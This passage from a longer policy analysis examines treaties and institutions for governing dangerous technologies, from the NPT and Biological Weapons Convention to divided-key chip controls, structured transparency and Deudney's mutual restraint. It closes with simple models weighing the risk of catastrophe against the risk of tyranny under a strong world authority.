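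Nobody has yet created a climate club with real penalties. Nordhaus assumes that countries would change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a version meant to comply with existing law. Large countries might retaliate even if it does comply, and Barrett warns that broad trade penalties could start a trade war.

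States could use the same method against a dangerous technology, for example by refusing to trade with any country that rejected inspections of its laboratories. It would work best on governments that value trade more than the technology.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear arms control

A government that fears invasion may value a nuclear bomb more than trade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. The five recognized nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

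In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and Bostrom credits this partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The number also stayed low because bombs are expensive to build and because some countries, such as Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection.

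India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. A country can evidently withstand sanctions if it is willing to become very poor and has a protector with a veto.

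When individual states punish a violation themselves, they can make it harder to verify compliance, as happened with Iran. In June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month. The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but Iran then restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

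The nuclear powers' own restraint has weakened. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty, which was the last legal limit on the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. China, which had no such limit, nearly doubled its arsenal to about 600 warheads between 2020 and 2025.

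For most of its term, New START was fairly easy to enforce because if one side built more missiles, the other could do the same. That threat works between two rivals of similar strength, but it becomes more complicated with three. The United States may want enough weapons to match Russia and China together, which neither of them would accept as equality.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Most governments have little reason to break it, because germs are slow and unpredictable weapons that may infect the attacker's own troops.

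The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the treaty's three official custodians. It employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but did not learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

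Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheaters and might expose commercial secrets. Cheating is hard to detect because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. Members set up a working group in 2022 to reconsider verification, but the convention still has no inspectors.

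Punishment is equally weak. A member can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained there in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

No country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1975. One reason may be the strong taboo that the convention expresses. Another may be that the weapons were not very useful, which will change if new techniques make them more precise or more deadly.

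### What evaluations of treaties have found

Four cases are a small sample, and famous treaties may not be typical. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in PNAS in 2022 by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, was the first systematic review of research on whether treaties work. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative evaluations. The team then combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

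Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. In other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results. They therefore advise governments to use enforcement mechanisms more often.

Barrett argues that trade treaties succeed because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so an injured country can retaliate against the offender alone. If a country stops limiting its emissions, however, the others cannot exclude it from the benefits of a cooler climate, and retaliating by emitting more would hurt everyone.

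The finding about enforcement is less certain than the one about trade. Governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may choose those they already intend to keep. Barrett also warns that if negotiators add penalties, governments may ask for weaker obligations to make sure they never face them. The averages can hide an outstanding success like the Montreal Protocol. Arms treaties are especially hard to evaluate because they mainly aim to prevent wars and weapons programmes that might not have happened anyway.

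A high rate of compliance doesn't settle whether treaties protect shared goods either. Barrett notes that states nearly always obey the treaties they join, but they may join only those that require little more than they would have done anyway.

### A technology with one fatal use

The ozone treaty survived several years of illegal CFC production, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal. But if a single use of a technology could destroy civilization, a treaty restricting it might fail to prevent disaster if just one of 190 countries broke the rules. As with other weakest-link goods, everyone's protection would depend on the country that did the least to provide it.

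In one of Harstad's models, countries keep an agreement because violators lose the benefits of future cooperation. If others notice a violation with probability *q*, and cooperation then ends for good, his condition for making the ideal cuts simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*)

where δ is how much a country values the next period's benefits compared with this period's. If others notice every violation, δ need only be 50 percent. If they notice one in ten, it must be about 91 percent. If the violation ends civilization, there is no next period, and the threat is empty.

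But a government would rarely want to cause such a disaster, since it would suffer too. A treaty would mainly have to prevent secret weapons programmes and careless research. Other states can punish these if they discover them in time, but they failed to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme in time.

Extreme danger could make cooperation easier. Nordhaus considers a case in which damage becomes unlimited once emissions pass a threshold. If the countries in a climate agreement are just below that threshold, none can gain by leaving, because its own emissions would cause the catastrophe. He warns that such an agreement might still fail if several countries entered and left at once. Governments would also have to know roughly where the threshold was, and they might not know this for an untested technology.

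A long record without disaster is weak evidence that the arrangements are safe. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been about 44 percent. At a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, it would have been about 92 percent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, although the two figures imply very different risks over the next few centuries. For a technology that would kill everyone on its first misuse, the record is even less informative, because anyone alive to examine it would find no failures, however large the risk had been.

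## Whether a strong global authority can be limited, and how the risks compare

An authority that no state can resist may also be able to escape its own limits. Borders makes this objection to Bostrom in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, quoting an essay by Edmund Burke. Burke wrote that people appoint governors to protect them from one another and then face a harder problem, "how to be defended against the Governors". He later explained that the essay was a satire, but the problem is real. Borders thinks checks and balances last only for a while. This is too pessimistic about national governments, since the American system has lasted more than two centuries. But a world authority might lack a protection that Americans had at the start.

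In 1788 James Madison estimated that the new federal government could raise at most 30,000 soldiers, while the states could call on nearly half a million armed citizens. A federal army of that size might have coerced one small state, but not all the states together.

A world authority would need a similar balance, which is hard in a world with superpowers. Suppose all states together have a strength of 100, and the strongest has *m*. To restrain that state, the authority needs a strength *a* greater than *m*. But if the strongest state sides with the authority, the other states can resist the two of them only if *a* + *m* is less than 100 − *m*. Both conditions can hold only if *m* is less than a third of the total. In 2024 the United States accounted for about 37 percent of world military spending. Spending is a crude measure of strength, and a few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger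 opponent. Still, the calculation suggests that force alone would not keep an authority in check, especially since the states would also have to agree to resist it.

### Rules that could restrain an authority

The table lists the main proposals.

| Limit | How someone could evade it | Effect in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow mandate** | Call more activities dangerous | No power over an unlisted danger |
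| **Divided keys** | Capture or bypass the keyholders | A few refusals can block action |
| **Structured transparency** | Change what the system searches for | Investigators may get information too slowly |
| **Rotating or federal control** | Refuse to hand over power | Disputes can leave nobody in charge |
| **Expiry dates** | Keep renewing the powers | None at first |
| **Mutual restraint among states** | Rearm in secret | Slow by design |

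A narrow mandate would list the technologies that the authority may control, and a court could overrule the authority on anything else. Limiting an authority this way is easier for uranium than for biology or AI. Biology and AI have so many uses that an authority over either could interfere in much of ordinary life without exceeding its mandate.

Somebody also has to be able to add to the list. Requiring a new treaty for every addition may leave the authority helpless against a new black ball, but the list hardly limits the authority if it can add whatever it likes. A compromise would let the authority act on an unlisted danger for 30 days and then require the states' approval, though the worst abuses might take less time than that.

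### Divided keys

A system of divided keys lets the authority act only if several independent parties consent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. The chips would accept a new rule only if a minimum number of parties had signed it, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions.

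It is difficult to choose how many keyholders must approve an action. Suppose there are seven keyholders who decide independently. Each has a 10 percent chance of approving an abuse of power and a 10 percent chance of refusing a justified action.

| Consents needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | Almost 0 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
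| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | Almost 0 | 52% |

Requiring four or five consents gives good protection against both errors. Requiring all seven, as a treaty with universal vetoes does, would block about half of all justified actions. But these results depend heavily on the keyholders being independent. If four of them rely on the same superpower for their defence, that superpower may in effect control enough consents to get an action approved.

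*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also notes that an update could change how the chips accept later updates, so the keyholders could vote to abolish the safeguard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a permanent set of basic rules that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights.

They also propose a way for rival blocs to share control without trusting each other. Each bloc would make its own security processor, every chip would contain both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly use a back door in its own processor to break the rules. But a bloc that could make its processor misbehave on command could lock everyone's chips.

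Speed is another problem. If a chip needs a new licence every three months, its owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Daily licences would let the keyholders respond to an emergency much faster, but would also let them cut off an opponent within a day.

Dividing keys among several people restrains only the equipment that needs those keys. An authority with loyal soldiers could still use force without the keyholders' consent, or use force against the keyholders.

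### Structured transparency

Bostrom accepts that a surveillance system kept on standby could become "turnkey totalitarianism", because a leader would only have to be willing to switch it on. He suggests reducing this danger through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision.

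Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, develop the idea. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. They divide the task into five parts. In a system that checked laboratories' orders for DNA, these might work as follows:

- **Input privacy:** the system checks an order without showing it to the inspector.
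- **Output privacy:** the inspector cannot work out the order from the result.
- **Input verification:** the inspector can confirm that the order is genuine.
- **Output verification:** the laboratory and the inspector can confirm that the system ran the agreed check.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the check without the consent of the agreed parties.

Cryptography can already do some of this. For example, three states can calculate their combined stock of a dangerous material without revealing their individual stocks. Each state splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. Each then publishes the sum of the three numbers it holds, and these sums add up to the combined stock.

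The example also shows why a single technique is not enough. Two of the states could together subtract their own stocks from the total and learn the third's, which is a failure of output privacy. A state could also enter a false figure, so the system would need to start from a trustworthy measurement.

The main advantage of these methods is that they may help with overseeing those who run a surveillance system. An ordinary auditor has to see sensitive information and could misuse it. Trask and colleagues argue that, with the right cryptography, even a small organization could check, without seeing the underlying data, that a powerful one was following the rules. A small country or a civil liberties group could then audit a global surveillance system.

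But these tools can keep any search private, whatever its purpose. Trask and colleagues warn that people should always ask for whom an arrangement is ideal. A system that scanned everyone's messages for plans to commit mass murder could scan them just as privately for plans to vote against the government. The protection therefore depends on who controls the search. National experience is not very encouraging. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the scholar Steven Feldstein's observation that even democracies with strong oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs".

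Encrypted computation can also be slow, which matters if the police have only minutes to stop an attack. Designers could add an emergency override, but anyone who wanted to abuse the system would then try to control the override. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a system that is highly effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

### Rotation and expiry dates

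If countries take turns leading an authority, none has long to entrench itself. After its dictator, Tito, died in 1980, Yugoslavia rotated the leadership of its collective presidency each year among its republics and provinces. In May 1991, when it was Croatia's turn, Serbia and its allies blocked the Croatian candidate, and the country had no head of state for over six weeks while it was breaking apart. Rotation depends on each leader's willingness to hand over power, and it may fail during a crisis, when a clear chain of command matters most.

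Federal control would leave most armed forces with the member states, which would make a seizure of power harder. It would also make enforcement slower, since the members could refuse to send their troops.

Expiry dates let a government act at once, and its powers end unless somebody renews them. But renewal can become routine. The US Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two, along with a third temporary power, lapsed in 2020 after Congress failed to agree on an extension. Expiry dates can therefore work, though perhaps only after many years.

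Expiry dates work better for legal powers than for equipment. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when a worse government took over. An expiry date would be more convincing if the equipment stopped working, or the authority had to dismantle it, when too few keyholders renewed its licence.

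### Deudney's mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney would avoid creating a powerful authority. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, because people are in danger if nobody restrains violence or if one ruler controls all of it. In an interview, *Theory Talk #60*, he calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the parties restrain one another and none of them rules. His model is the early United States, where the states formed a union partly to avoid both war among themselves and a central despot.

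He argues that technology determines how much anarchy people can survive. When weapons are weak and slow, separate states can protect themselves by building up their own forces. Nuclear missiles can destroy a country within an hour, so gathering more of them makes everyone less safe. He proposes reducing the number of weapons ready for use and lengthening the time needed to use them.

Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, says early supporters of a world state proposed many checks and balances, but none that seemed strong enough to rely on. His own plan has several parts:

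- An inventory would cover all the world's bomb material, which would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium, and states would stop making plutonium.
- No state or world body would have nuclear weapons ready for use.
- States would keep the means to rebuild some weapons in heavily defended sites, which they would all monitor. He calls this a "recessed deterrent".
- Several authorities would have to agree before anyone used a weapon, and states would change their own constitutions to match.
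- Leaders who broke the rules would face criminal charges in courts anywhere.
- States could withdraw from the union.

Deudney suggests that the plan might include ceremonies where leaders occasionally gather to watch a nuclear explosion from the closest safe distance, so that nobody forgets what the weapons do.

A union like this would be much less likely to become a tyranny than a world state, because it would have almost no forces of its own. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig objects that it would therefore be too weak. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a state that kept some would have an enormous advantage over those that disarmed. During the 1946 negotiations, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 percent guarantee against cheating was not good enough. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war could reassure everyone.

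The recessed deterrent is a partial answer, because the other states could rebuild their weapons if one of them cheated. A hidden arsenal would give the cheater an advantage only until the others had rearmed. But the cheater might attack and win before then, and in a crisis every state would fear being the last to rearm. This could recreate the incentives of Bostrom's "safe first strike".

Craig also thinks the United States would dominate the union, and that Russia and China would therefore refuse to join, as Stalin refused the Baruch Plan. This objection depends on his reading of other work in which Deudney favours American leadership, and it would be weaker against a union that the great powers designed together. It also applies to Craig's own world state, which he admits the great powers would reject if one of them controlled it. It is also unclear how the world would get from the present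 system to Deudney's. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, asks how to persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons without the violence and hierarchy that the theory is meant to avoid.

Mutual restraint works best for weapons that only states can make. Delay is useful if the danger is a leader launching missiles too quickly, but harmful if police have to stop the release of a pathogen. Deudney would add common standards of policing and open laboratories, but these would not reliably stop one determined person.

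### A simple comparison of the risks

The safeguards cannot remove all danger of tyranny, so the question is how much danger would be acceptable. The model below is only an illustration.

Suppose the risk of civilizational devastation is 0.2 percent a year without a strong authority. Over a century, the risk is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. An authority that cut the yearly risk to 0.05 percent would reduce the risk over the century to about 5 percent.

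Let *D*₀ and *D*₁ be the risks over the century without and with the authority. Let *t* be the chance that the authority becomes a lasting tyranny, provided that the world escapes devastation, and let *w* be how bad such a tyranny would be compared with devastation. The authority is worth having only if

*t* < (*D*₀ − *D*₁) / (*w* × (1 − *D*₁))

*t* must be below about 14 percent if tyranny is as bad as devastation (*w* = 1), and below about 5 percent if tyranny is three times as bad. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

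| Assumption | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny, if as bad as devastation | If three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| **As above** | 14% | 5% |
| **Yearly risk is ten times lower (0.02%, cut to 0.005%)** | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| **Yearly risk is five times higher (1%, cut to 0.25%)** | 53% | 18% |
| **The authority only halves the yearly risk** | 10% | 3% |
| **Founding it carries a 5% chance of a devastating war** | 9% | 3% |
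| **Without it, lasting tyranny has a 5% chance anyway** | 18% | 9% |

The comparison depends most on how high the risk is to begin with. Two people who agree about everything else could reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the world is ten times as dangerous as the other does.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs well. Theory Talks quotes Deudney as saying that there are no good grounds for confident answers about how likely nuclear war is or what would happen in one, and nuclear weapons are a much more familiar danger than technologies that haven't been invented. Any estimate of how much a strong global authority would reduce risk is a guess, because no such authority has ever existed. Caplan's estimate of a 25 percent chance of tyranny under a single world government is one of the few published figures, and it covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about 3 percent a century,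 which would be acceptable on the original assumptions, but the risk would be too high if most of it fell in the first century.

The weight *w* is partly a moral judgement. People could recover from devastation short of extinction, so a permanent tyranny might be far more than three times as bad. If it were ten times as bad, the highest acceptable chance would fall to 1.4 percent. If the devastation were human extinction, *w* might be below 1, since people living under a tyranny would at least be alive.

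The model is also useful for judging safeguards. In *Singleton*, Armstrong warns that showing that a feature such as complete transparency would make a world government safer doesn't show that such a government would be better than none. Suppose dividing the keys reduces an authority's chance of becoming a tyranny from 10 percent to 4 percent but slows emergency action, raising the yearly risk of devastation from 0.05 percent to 0.1 percent. The table gives the expected harm over a century, on a scale where certain devastation counts as 100.

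| | Tyranny as bad as devastation | Tyranny three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| **No authority** | 18 | 18 |
| **Authority without keys** | 14 | 33 |
| **Authority with keys** | 13 | 20 |

The keys improve the result in both columns. But if tyranny is three times as bad, an authority with keys is still slightly worse than no authority.

### Partial governance

Smaller measures might provide much of the safety at much less risk, and Bostrom recommends several for biotechnology. The last column of the table below is mostly inference.

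| Measure | Benefit | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Background checks and monitoring in some laboratories** | Keep dangerous people away from new techniques | People elsewhere, once the techniques become easy |
| **Licences for amateur biology** | Discourage risky experiments at home | Anyone who ignores the law |
| **DNA synthesis by a few closely watched providers** | Lets providers refuse dangerous orders | Machines that people already own |
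| **Tracking of key materials and checks on customers** | Reveal suspicious purchases | Weapons made from ordinary supplies |
| **Better protection for whistleblowers and higher safety standards worldwide** | Expose violations and prevent accidents | Well-hidden state programmes |
| **Broader reviews by funders and ethics committees** | Stop research that would make attacks easier | Secret or privately funded research |
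| **Outbreak monitoring, public health services and air filters** | Limit the harm from any outbreak | Pathogens that spread too fast |

Bostrom warns that these steps, even with a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, would cover "only special subsets of scenarios" and might protect only temporarily. They would do nothing about nuclear weapons that were easy to make, or about a first strike.

How much of the safety modest steps provide depends on how much of the danger comes from foreseeable sources. If such steps in several fields halve the yearly risk in the model, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the risk over a century falls from 18 to about 10 percent. That is about two-thirds of the reduction the strong authority would achieve. If they cut the yearly risk by only a quarter, they achieve about a third of the authority's reduction.

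Success with modest steps also weakens the case for a strong authority. Without those steps, the authority is worth adding if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below about 14 percent. Once they have halved the risk of devastation, that threshold falls to about 5 percent, even if tyranny is no worse than devastation.

The main objection to modest steps is that they may lead to central control. A register of people who order DNA could become a register of everyone who buys chemicals, and an agency that inspects laboratories could ask to inspect homes. Bostrom himself thinks society might drift towards total surveillance without a crisis, because each new use of the data is convenient. Even so, Tabarrok accepts modest policing of the most dangerous technologies.

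In *Singleton*, Armstrong looks for countries that took steps that could lead to tyranny and tries to find out what stopped them from going further. He points out that Britain installed huge numbers of security cameras and remained a democracy, so surveillance does not automatically lead to tyranny. However, British citizens could still vote out their government, and most of the cameras lacked facial recognition software.

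The model allows a rough estimate of how much the modest steps could raise the chance of a strong world authority before they did more harm than good. Halving the yearly risk lowers the expected harm by nearly 9 points. Suppose the steps also raise the chance of such an authority by 10 percentage points, the authority has a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, and tyranny is three times as bad as devastation. The added harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 3, or 6 points, so the steps are still worth taking. They would stop being worth taking if they raised the chance of a strong authority by more than about 15 percentage points.

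Some modest steps are also easier to reverse than others. A government can repeal a licensing rule in a day, and air filters give nobody power over anyone else. A worldwide database of researchers' purchases and movements would be harder to undo, because people could keep copies after the law that created it expired.
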